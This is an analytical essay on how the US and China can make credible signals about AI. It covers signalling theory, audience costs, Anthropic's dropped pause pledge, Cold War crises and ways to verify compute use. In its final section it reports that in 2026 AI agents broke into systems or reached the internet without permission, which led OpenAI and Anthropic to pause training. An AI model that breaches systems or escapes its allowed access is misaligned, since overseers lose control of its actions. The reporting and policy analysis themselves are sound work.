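Fearon studied a simple game in which a defender chooses how large a signal to send, and a challenger sees it and decides whether to press its claim. If the challenger does, the defender fights or gives way. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the equilibria he found, leaders never bluff by paying for a signal (sunk costs) or staking their reputation on one (tied hands) and then giving way when challenged.

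Any signal that a bluffer would be willing to send would soon stop being convincing. If a small mobilisation were enough to deter the challenger, every leader unwilling to fight would order one, and the challenger would stop taking small mobilisations seriously. To be convincing, a leader has to sacrifice more than a bluffer would give up for the prize, or make a vow so public that backing down would hurt the leader more than fighting.

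Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though it creates a greater risk of war. Suppose that holding a disputed province is worth 10 to a leader and that a convincing signal has to put 6 at stake. If the challenger backs off, a leader who sank the 6 gains 4 overall, while one who staked 6 of reputation keeps the full 10. The extra risk arises when the challenger does not back off. A leader who expects to lose 3 by fighting and nothing by giving way would normally give way. If the same leader has made a vow and would lose 6 by breaking it, the leader will fight. The two countries may then go to war over something the defender would otherwise have conceded.

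Fearon's finding that leaders do not bluff depends on treating the two kinds of cost separately. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation both costs money and raises the chance of victory, so it sinks costs and ties hands at once. His model includes both effects, and in it leaders can bluff in equilibrium. Fearon called it a puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffs in his own game does not seem to hold in every real case. An observer therefore cannot assume that a state is sincere because its action was expensive.

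Tying hands carries different risks when the sender is promising restraint. Breaking the promise would mean attacking, so a penalty for breaking it makes war less likely. But the promise can become a handicap for the sender if circumstances change, for example if it has sworn not to automate its air defences and its rival then automates its bombers. A prudent government will want a way out in such a case, and a rival that notices the way out will trust the promise less.

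### Do audiences punish broken promises?

Tying hands works only if somebody will punish a leader who breaks a promise. Fearon theorized that the leader's own public does this, and called the political damage "audience costs."

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard challenged audience cost theory in their 2011 article "The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound". They argued that leaders avoid unambiguous threats to keep their options open, that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech, and that authoritarian opponents may not understand that a democratic leader has anything at stake. A year later, the historian Marc Trachtenberg published a study of a dozen crises between great powers. He found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them, as Quek notes, and had trouble finding a case in which they mattered much.

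In a 2007 survey experiment, Michael Tomz told Americans about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in another the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The outcome for the victim was the same, but respondents disapproved more of the president who had made the empty threat. An experiment can detect this disapproval where archives may not, because if leaders fear it, they will avoid making empty threats and historians will have few cases to study.

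Later experiments qualified the result. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found in 2016 that some of the disapproval is for threatening force at all, whether or not the leader follows through. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that voters are more forgiving when a president explains that new information changed the decision.

Tomz and Trachtenberg may both be right, because they asked different questions. Tomz's experiments tested whether citizens disapprove of a broken threat once a researcher has told them about it. Trachtenberg asked whether such disapproval mattered in real crises. His evidence bears more directly on whether a foreign government will believe a signal, though few of the leaders he studied may have tried to make a threat credible by risking public disapproval.

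Nearly all this research concerns threats, but a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, cited by Patell and Guest, concluded that audience costs can make promises not to harm a rival credible. Patell and Guest are more doubtful about promises concerning AI. They find it unclear whether American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

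Secrecy weakens this penalty, as it weakens the loss of reputation that Sartori described. Voters are unlikely to enforce the Shenzhen pledge, for example, because they would probably never hear of a breach.

Authoritarian leaders can face audience costs too, as Quek observes. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, has studied how Beijing uses street protests to create them. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the government let crowds demonstrate outside American missions, which made it politically harder for leaders to appear soft. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, the government prevented protests, which left more room for compromise. Both episodes involved national anger at a foreign power. Similar crowds seem unlikely to demand that China keep a promise of restraint to the United States.

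### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A public promise about AI can bind the company that makes it only loosely. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy.

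Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that a single company could hardly meet the strictest requirements. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

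Until then, the policy had changed the company's conduct. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which included software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It says it could do this alone and at reasonable cost. Anthropic thus kept the pledge while doing so was easy and withdrew it before it became difficult. By the company's account, it restructured the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it never refused a pause that the policy required.

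This sequence matters for signalling because a promise's strength is limited by the least damaging way out of it. If a pledge's maker would lose 10 by breaking it but only 2 by revising it, an observer should expect the pledge to hold only when the gain from abandoning it is less than 2. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, though Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have read the old text as "binding ourselves to the mast". The policy also had an escape clause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version allowed looser safeguards only in an extreme emergency. The second version allowed them whenever a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

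Anthropic seems to have lost little by revising its pledge. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments and complained that it had let the pledge look more binding than it was. The financial effect is harder to see. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) reports that the change came as Anthropic secured $30 billion in new funding. Investors negotiate such sums well in advance, so the money does not measure their reaction, but there is no sign that they withdrew support because of the change. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the revision at first and became more positive after studying the company's reasons. Levendusky and Horowitz found that voters were similarly lenient when they heard a good explanation for a change of course.

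Anthropic would have lost revenue and its place in the race by pausing, so few observers could have dismissed a pause as publicity. Williams and Freund call such a pause a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously. They doubt that a published report of unacceptable risk would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. The first pause by a leading laboratory at such a loss to itself would have given foreign governments unusually good evidence for judging the shared danger of AI.

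In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders can at least dispute the reports. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that, on the report's evidence alone, the reviewers would probably have rejected its conclusion that the risk was very low, though more evidence had since appeared. Anthropic did not yet require outside review for its current models, so such reviews depended largely on its goodwill.

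### What a foreign observer should infer

The episode gives an official in Beijing only weak evidence that Anthropic never meant to pause. A company that sincerely wanted to pause, but only if its competitors did too, would have had good reason to revise the policy, while one that never meant to pause could have kept the pledge and argued each time that its models fell short of the threshold. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to make that argument. The episode is stronger evidence of how competition affects such pledges. If a company that had made safety central to its reputation would not hold to a unilateral pause, an observer should expect little from similar pledges by its rivals. Eleven other companies had adopted comparable frameworks, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

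Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay may be easier to believe because they are conditional. It promises to hold back a highly capable model for as long as it has a clear lead, and to delay if all its competitors have strong safeguards and its own fall short. A company loses much less by waiting when its rivals are not about to overtake it, so it has less temptation to break these promises. However, Anthropic has to judge for itself whether the conditions apply, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so. Two governments could make similar conditional promises to each other, but each would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise.

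The company's reversal does not show whether Washington would keep its word. Governments, unlike companies, can write a promise into a law or a treaty, and they answer to different audiences. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that companies may also think about the costs of a signal differently from governments. But private companies largely control American AI, so a presidential promise about how the country develops it will depend on companies that the promise does not bind. CSET considers public and private commitments a powerful signal when they reinforce each other. A law requiring American laboratories to do what the president had promised would be stronger, since neither the president nor the companies could change it alone.

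A state's pledge, like Anthropic's, is only as firm as the procedure for changing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a responsible officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company's mission. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. Anthropic issued three further versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026. A president can abandon a spoken pledge, such as the one from Shenzhen, even faster and without publishing anything.

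Treaties usually require a country to give notice before it withdraws. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, let either country leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The United States gave notice in December 2001, and its withdrawal took effect the following June. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but did little about it at the time, and did not present a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer until 2018. The treaty had not prevented the United States from withdrawing, and the consequences came slowly, but Russia had six months' warning before the limits lapsed. A similar notice period in an agreement on AI would give a rival less time to respond than it might seem, because a new generation of models can appear within six months.

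## How governments read each other's signals

A costly signal works only if the rival notices that it is costly, understands why the sender sent it anyway and revises its beliefs to match. This is hard to test in real crises because a government that mobilises troops is usually also making speeches and sending envoys, so it is hard to tell which action influenced its rival. Political scientists therefore use laboratory games, where they can isolate a single signal, and archives large enough to compare many signals statistically.

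### Costly signals in the laboratory

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, ran three controlled experiments on sunk costs. He randomly assigned high resolve to some senders, so that differences in behaviour could not simply reflect personality. Senders could sink costs to deter a receiver, who then decided whether to yield. Resolved senders were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers did not yield as the senders had expected. Quek called this a sender-receiver gap. One plausible explanation is that receivers don't consider how an unresolved sender would have behaved in the same position.

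A government has less reason to spend money on a signal if it expects that its rival may not believe it. Suppose a sincere government can spend 6 on a signal and will gain 10 if the rival believes it. If the government thinks the chance of that is only even, its expected gain is 5, which is less than the signal costs, so it should not send it. This may help explain why states seldom sink costs to signal resolve, as the theory describes. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) examined the examples of sunk costs in the mainstream literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. If such cases are so rare, a rival that sees a government spend heavily has good reason to look for some other purpose.

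The size of the cost also matters. In another set of experiments, presented at the Australian National University, Quek found that the credibility of a sunk-cost signal follows a logistic curve. Small costs add little credibility, larger ones add much more, and eventually further increases add little. The pattern held when he repeated the experiment in China. If observers judge each act separately, five small sacrifices may add less credibility than one large one. Signals that tie hands began to gain credibility at low cost, which is hard to reconcile with Quek's 2020 result that, among small costs, only reducible ones add credibility.

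Threats that cost nothing to make can work better in the laboratory than theory predicts. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011), Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter paid people to play a game in which a defender tries to keep out potential entrants. Costless threats deterred opponents in the early rounds, and defenders who had made a threat became more eager to fight. That may be one reason the threats worked, since a threat that changes what the speaker will do next is not entirely cheap talk.

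These experiments all concern threats, whereas much of the diplomacy on AI is about reassurance. Researchers have tested reassurance in games based on the security dilemma, in which two states that want only safety arm against each other out of fear. Cooperative signals helped well-meaning players trust each other, but by much less than the standard theory predicts. Players who began with little trust cooperated much less. These results are discouraging for Washington and Beijing, though laboratory players, unlike foreign ministries, have no analysts to consult and no long record of the other player's conduct.

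### What moved the White House over Berlin

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) examines how the White House judged Soviet resolve during the Berlin crisis. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin. The dispute continued through the building of the Berlin Wall in August 1961 and a standoff between American and Soviet tanks that October. Katagiri and Min digitised more than 18,000 declassified documents from the State Department, the White House and the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a CIA unit that translated foreign broadcasts and press statements. They used statistical learning to turn the texts into weekly measures of what Soviet and East German officials said in private, what they said in public, and how resolved the White House thought Moscow was.

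Material actions influenced the White House's assessments most, followed by private statements and then public ones. Public statements also varied more from one to another, which made them harder to interpret. The standard theory of costly signals instead puts private statements last and ranks public statements at least as high as actions, because speaking publicly makes it harder for the speaker to back down.

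Whether a government acts or only speaks matters more than whether it speaks privately or publicly. In an April 2018 draft, Katagiri and Min wrote that neither private nor public statements had a substantively noteworthy effect on American perceptions of threat compared with material actions. Private statements ranked second, far behind actions. A government that has to choose between finding a better channel for its message and taking a more substantial action should usually take the action.

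Katagiri and Min attribute the result to officials' limited attention. In their draft, they count more than 10,700 entries on Berlin from the Soviet Union alone in the broadcast service's files for 1958 to 1963, or about five a day. Of the 172 meetings the US National Security Council held between 1958 and President Kennedy's death in November 1963, only 13 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin, and only two discussed nothing else. Officials with so little time will notice a wall going up but may miss a change of tone from one day's broadcasts to the next.

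This evidence comes from one crisis between two governments that had been quarrelling over Germany for more than a decade, and its main signals were threats. Moscow also chose when to act and when to talk, so the weeks of dramatic action may have been weeks when American officials had other reasons for alarm. The actions over Berlin were also unusually easy to see, whereas a decision not to train a dangerous AI model leaves nothing to photograph. The advantage of actions over words may carry over to AI only when the actions leave visible traces.

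### Leaders and intelligence services

Leaders and intelligence services in the same government may also look at different evidence when they judge an adversary's long-term intentions. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo proposed this theory, which she calls selective attention, and compared it with two others in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). One holds that states look at costly behaviour, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding international organisation. The other holds that they look at changes in the adversary's armed forces.

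She tested the theories on British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and on American assessments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. The evidence fitted selective attention better than either of the other theories.

On this theory, political leaders give great weight to vivid information, especially their personal impressions of the other country's leaders. A face-to-face meeting is concrete and emotional, so a leader remembers it and draws on it later, while a table of missile numbers is dull even if it is reliable. Intelligence services spend much of their effort tracking an adversary's weapons, become expert in them, and use them to predict what the adversary intends.

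Vivid impressions can be badly wrong. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came away believing he could rely on Hitler's word. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev also left him with a favourable impression, which later events largely supported. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right, because that would have required finding out what the Nazi and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions were. A sender can therefore use her findings to learn which evidence observers notice, but not whether they choose it well.

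Intelligence services will probably find AI harder to assess than missiles. A copy of a model fits on a few disks, so analysts who are used to counting weapons are likely to count chips, data centres and drones instead. In November 2026, such an analyst in China would have paid most attention to the new American chip rule, while Xi may have given more weight to his conversation with Trump three days later. The two could have given quite different accounts of American intentions without either ignoring the evidence.

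### Hawks and doves

A leader's existing opinion of the adversary also affects how they interpret its signals. Yarhi-Milo expects hawks, who already think the adversary is hostile, to discount even a costly act of reassurance. They may suspect a trick, or conclude that the adversary acted for economic or domestic reasons and would have done the same even if its plans were hostile. Hawks pay much closer attention to costly acts that look hostile, because these fit their beliefs.

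Observers also disagree about what an act is evidence of, as Jervis pointed out. An American who thinks the Communist Party fears losing control of AI will see Chinese rules for chatbots as evidence of caution that could extend to weapons. One who thinks the rules exist to censor political speech will learn nothing from them about weapons.

Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun studied this kind of motivated reasoning, in which people accept evidence that suits their outlook and resist evidence that does not. *The Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments they ran on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to revise their beliefs in response to costly signals of reassurance were those who needed reassurance least, even though hawks had the most room to change their minds. The signals therefore widened the gap between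 hawks' and doves' beliefs. The respondents were ordinary citizens, but Yarhi-Milo's archival evidence makes it plausible that officials behave similarly.

A single act can narrow the gap between a dove's and a hawk's estimates of a rival's sincerity. In a hypothetical case, the dove is 50% sure that the rival is sincere and the hawk is 20% sure. The rival then cancels a weapons programme, which sincere states would do 90% of the time and insincere ones 10% of the time. If both observers accept these figures, the dove becomes 90% sure and the hawk 69%, so the gap narrows from 30 percentage points to 21.

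Now suppose each observer thinks the rival may be short of money, in which case it would cancel the programme 90% of the time whatever its intentions. The hawk puts the chance of a shortage at 50% and the dove at 10%. The hawk would now expect an insincere rival to cancel the programme 50% of the time, the average of 90% and 10%, while the dove would expect it 18% of the time. After a cancellation, the hawk's belief that the rival is sincere rises only from 20% to 31%, while the dove's rises from 50% to 83%, and the gap between them grows to 52 points.

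The hawk in this example has followed Bayes' rule and may be right about the rival's finances. Yarhi-Milo's test for bias is whether two people with the same starting beliefs and the same degree of uncertainty respond differently to the same evidence. An outsider can rarely apply that test to a foreign cabinet. It is more useful for the sender to ask which innocent or selfish explanation the hawk will give, because the sender may be able to rule it out. If a state cancels a weapons programme while its treasury is full, the hawk will find it harder to attribute the decision to a lack of money.

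### One act, several audiences

Leaders often address one audience while another is listening. On 3 November 1969, President Nixon appealed to the "silent majority" of Americans to support his policy in Vietnam. Katagiri and Min recount in their draft that the North Vietnamese accused him of using the speech to undermine secret peace talks.

A more dangerous misunderstanding arose in October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The United States and the Soviet Union had arranged a ceasefire, but Israel then encircled an Egyptian army, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that his country might intervene alone. On the night of 24 October, the Nixon administration put American forces around the world on a heightened alert, DEFCON 3, to show its resolve. Brezhnev had no intention of joining the fighting and could not see what had provoked the alert. Many Soviet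 leaders concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from Watergate, and others underestimated how serious the alert was.

Katagiri and Min credit private communication with ending the standoff. This probably overrates private messages in general, since Brezhnev's warning also came in a letter to Nixon. Still, Soviet leaders disagreed about what the alert meant, even though it was rare, conspicuous and risky. Nixon's troubles at home gave them a ready explanation unrelated to the Middle East.

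Each agency in a rival government reports to the leadership on what it knows best. The foreign ministry studies diplomatic notes, the armed forces study military exercises, and the trade ministry studies export rules. In September 2026, for example, China's commerce ministry treated Amodei's essay as White House policy.

Chinese military writers had earlier drawn a similar conclusion from the board game Go. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017, it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. AlphaGo was built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. DeepMind's researchers wanted to show what their methods could do, and Google, whose search engine China blocked, presumably also wanted goodwill in China. The US government had no part in either match.

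Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections between Google DeepMind's capabilities and broader U.S ...", according to a 2025 analysis by Xiao that Patell and Guest quote. In Xiao's account, they saw private companies' capabilities as an extension of the state's.

The filters suggest how the analysts could have reached their conclusion. A machine that defeats a champion in a game with a long history in China is far more vivid than a technical paper. Military analysts look for military uses, and Go is a game about surrounding an opponent's forces. They also had to guess how an American company relates to its government. China's ruling party expects companies to help the army, so Chinese officers may well have assumed something similar about Google. Each step is understandable, but the matches proved only that DeepMind could master a game with fixed rules in which both players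 see the whole board, not that the Pentagon could use the program or wanted to.

Later events gave the Chinese reading some support. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven, although it decided not to renew the contract after thousands of employees protested in 2018. By 2025, as Patell and Guest note, the Pentagon had made awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. They add that rivals may believe companies and the government are closely linked even where the real links are limited. Washington would find it hard to correct that belief with a denial, because a government that secretly directed its companies would deny it too.

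Foreign observers may attribute a company's strength to its home country without doing the same for its restraint. A Chinese hawk can count a breakthrough at Google as an American capability. If Google then holds back a dangerous model, the same hawk can point out that the Pentagon has other suppliers. An American company's caution may therefore do less to reassure Beijing than its achievements do to alarm it.

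### Designing an action that a rival will believe

Suppose Washington wants to convince Beijing that it will keep humans in command of major military operations. It could publish a new doctrine, but that would be another public statement, the kind of signal the White House largely ignored during the Berlin crisis. It could also set up a small oversight office, but the expense would probably be too small to change Beijing's view, judging by Quek's curve.

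Cancelling a large programme of fully autonomous drones would be more persuasive. The decision would be rare and conspicuous, and Chinese intelligence could check whether the drones ever appeared. The Pentagon would be making the sacrifice, so Beijing would not have to guess whether a private company spoke for the state. If Congress had already approved the money, observers could not easily blame the decision on a lack of funds.

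A private letter could tell Beijing in advance what Washington was about to cancel, when and why. Washington could send such a letter without meaning it, so the letter alone would not be credible. But once the cancellation happened as described, Chinese officials would have less reason to invent a purpose for it, as Soviet leaders did in 1973. Trump could also explain the decision to Xi in person, since leaders seem to remember best what they hear face to face. His public account would have to match, because Chinese officials would also hear what he told American voters.

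Hawks in Beijing could still say that Washington cancelled the drone programme because the drones did not work. Washington could counter this by cancelling the programme after a successful public test, but the test would show China how far American drones had advanced, and the engineers would keep their knowledge. Hawks would also point to the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, and they would be partly right if it kept growing while the drone programme closed.

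How far Washington should go therefore depends on whom it needs to persuade. A modest but visible cut may be enough if the officials who decide Chinese policy are already inclined to believe in American restraint. If hawks decide, the same cut may only widen the disagreement in Beijing, and Washington would have to give up something that even the hawks could not attribute to money, technical failure or domestic politics.

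## What a rival can check for itself

Chinese intelligence could check whether a cancelled American drone ever appeared on a runway, but would have much more trouble checking whether an American company had stopped training a model.

### What outsiders can see

AI development needs chips, buildings, electricity and skilled people, which are hard to hide on a large scale. The methods and finished models are only information, so a state can conceal them much more easily.

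| What the rival wants to know | How it can find out | How the other state could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | Customs data, chip makers' sales, company accounts | Buy through firms in third countries |
| Data centres | Satellite images, building permits | Use ordinary-looking or underground buildings, or put up empty halls |
| Power supply | Utility records, infrared images | Generate power on site, or run idle machines |
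| Published models | Test them | Hold back the best ones |
| Research papers | Read them | Stop publishing the important results |
| Hiring | Job advertisements, professional profiles | Recruit through front companies |
| Laws | Official texts | Leave them unenforced, or grant secret exemptions |
| Algorithms | Spies, departing staff, clues in published models | Restrict them to a small team |
| Content of training runs | Spies, inspections | Declare a false purpose |
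| Internal safety work | Company reports, leaks | Publish only the favourable results |
| Undisclosed models | Spies, leaks | Deny that they exist |

Outsiders know much more about who owns chips than about where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and conspicuous ones, accounts for 15% of the chips.

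Large data centres are easier for satellites to find than small ones. Analysts often measure a data centre's size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling equipment, often towers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, so the site stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the sort of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

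Electricity use is a less specific clue, since cryptocurrency mines and paper mills also draw 10 MW day and night. A determined state might also avoid the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply that much.

A rival with a complete map of the data centres would still not know what their owners had learned to do with them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than comparable American ones. Senior American officials said it surprised them, although their government had watched China's chip supply closely for years. Anyone could study R1 after its release, but satellites could not have detected the algorithmic advances behind it beforehand.

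Outsiders can compare American and Chinese AI directly by testing published models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead. Such an estimate could be badly wrong if a laboratory is keeping a much better model private.

A rival can easily read a state's laws, but it is hard to tell from them whether companies have changed what they do. On 14 September 2026 China issued an updated AI safety framework that warned of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones. An American analyst could read the warning that day, but would need evidence from inside Chinese companies to learn whether anyone had changed a training run because of it.

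### Showing that nothing is there

A state can prove that it has a large data centre by showing the building, but to prove that it has no secret one, it would have to account for every building that could hold one. It is even harder to prove that a dangerous model is gone, because a state that deletes the model in front of inspectors cannot show them that no copy survives.

Failing to find a hidden site is good evidence that it doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it. In an example with invented numbers, a government thinks it 20% likely that its rival has a hidden site with 100,000 H100s, and believes that its satellites and spies would find such a site 70% of the time. If they find nothing, its estimate should fall to 7%. For a site with 1,000 H100s, which they would find only 10% of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate from 20% to only 18%. In either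 case, a confirmed discovery would show that the site exists.

Deliberate concealment makes even large sites less likely to be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

If inspectors know how many chips the factories have made and can find nearly all of them, the number missing limits what a state could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, after further tracing, about a million chips would remain unaccounted for. That is enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 each, so the limit is not yet very reassuring. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

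### Verification proposals and their readiness

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term (needing only engineering), in need of research and development, or speculative. It rates the mechanisms that a treaty would need most as the furthest from deployment.

Some forms of compute accounting, which tracks how much computing each developer does, are already possible. Cloud companies record who rented which chips and for how long, but their records don't cover chips that developers own. Ansari rates both a chip registry and a software method for checking a chip's location as near-term. In the location method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres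 away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a permitted site, if nobody has extracted the chip's secret key.

A meter on the chip itself that counts calculations would be more informative. In one design, a secure circuit holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip stops when it runs out. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters, and another 4 years to spread them widely enough. If they began in late 2026, the meters would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

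Inspections need no new technology. Inspectors can visit data centres, count chips and compare what they find with suppliers' records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking for hidden rooms during construction and installing security cameras. But visits take a lot of labour, and inspectors may miss what happens between them. A company may also fear that foreign inspectors will steal its methods.

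A developer could let inspectors check what a training run contained by saving copies of the model at intervals and giving them a short digital fingerprint of each copy. The inspectors would later choose a stretch of training, repeat it on computers that both sides trust, and see whether the result matched the next fingerprint. This would catch a developer who lied about a declared run, but would not reveal a run on undeclared chips. Ansari lists this method among those that still need research.

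A power meter is a simpler instrument that may show whether any large training run is under way. In ordinary training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) modelled a data centre whose operator tries to hide this rhythm. It found that a meter outside the operator's control could still detect synchronous training, and that hiding from the meter was expensive. However, other work with a similar rhythm can also register as training. The result also comes from a model, so it needs testing at real sites before a treaty relies on it.

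Ansari argues that treaty hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and cameras do, because no chip can be made secure against a determined state. A government that finds a broken seal knows that somebody interfered, even if it doesn't know what they did, and can ask why. The proposals are less developed on who would ask. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

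### The Soviet test moratorium

Washington and Moscow had a similar argument over nuclear tests in the 1980s. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing and invited the United States to join it. Mikhail Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, and it lasted more than 18 months. The Reagan administration dismissed it as propaganda and kept testing. Officials said the Soviet Union had rushed through a series of tests beforehand and did not need to test for a while, whereas America still needed to test new warheads. They also said they could not verify a complete ban.

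American officials did not need Gorbachev's word to know that large Soviet nuclear tests had stopped, because seismometers outside the Soviet Union could detect all but small underground tests. A small test was especially hard to rule out if it took place in a large cavity. In 1966 the United States had set off a nuclear device in a cavity inside a Mississippi salt dome, and the cavity weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold.

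Better instruments could have resolved the objection about verification but not the one about Soviet motives. Even if a perfect network of seismometers had confirmed that the Soviet Union had stopped testing, officials could still have thought that it stopped because it had nothing urgent to test.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers around the Soviet nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The first station began recording in July at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the site, and two more followed. Soviet governments had long resisted foreign monitoring, so letting American scientists work so close to a secret site was informative in itself. But the Reagan administration gave the stations little weight. They were a private arrangement, they covered one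 test site, and they had no nuclear explosions to measure during the Soviet moratorium on testing. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it did not let the stations record its tests.

The stations did show how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which mattered for an American accusation. A treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion, Y, from its seismic magnitude, m, with a formula of roughly this form:

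m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

The constant *a* depends on the rock. The hard, old rock of eastern Kazakhstan transmits waves better than the rock of Nevada, which raises *a* by about 0.35. An analyst who used the Nevada figure for a Soviet test would overestimate its size by a factor of about 2.9 (10 to the power of 0.35/0.75), so a lawful explosion of 150 kilotons would look like one of 440 kilotons. American agencies already corrected for some of this difference, but disagreed about how large the correction should be.

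The two governments then measured each other's explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists attended a test in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans attended one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each team ran a cable down a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and scientists calculated the size of the explosion from how fast it shortened. They could compare this figure with the seismic readings and work out the right constant for the site.

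American officials had insisted on the cable method, and they concluded that it worked. In June 1990 the two countries signed a new verification protocol to the 1974 treaty, which combined the cables with seismic stations and inspections. The treaty came into force that December, more than 16 years after it was signed. The United States kept testing until September 1992 and stopped because Congress required it to. Seven years of evidence about Soviet tests had settled how to measure an explosion but had not persuaded the White House to stop American tests.

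### The training pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had paused some training after AI agents broke into systems or reached the internet without permission. Most of the halted work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's first pause, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's.

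| Pause | What stopped | For how long | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments, and cyber tests of unreleased models | Several weeks for the training; some environments stayed paused | Training outside those environments |
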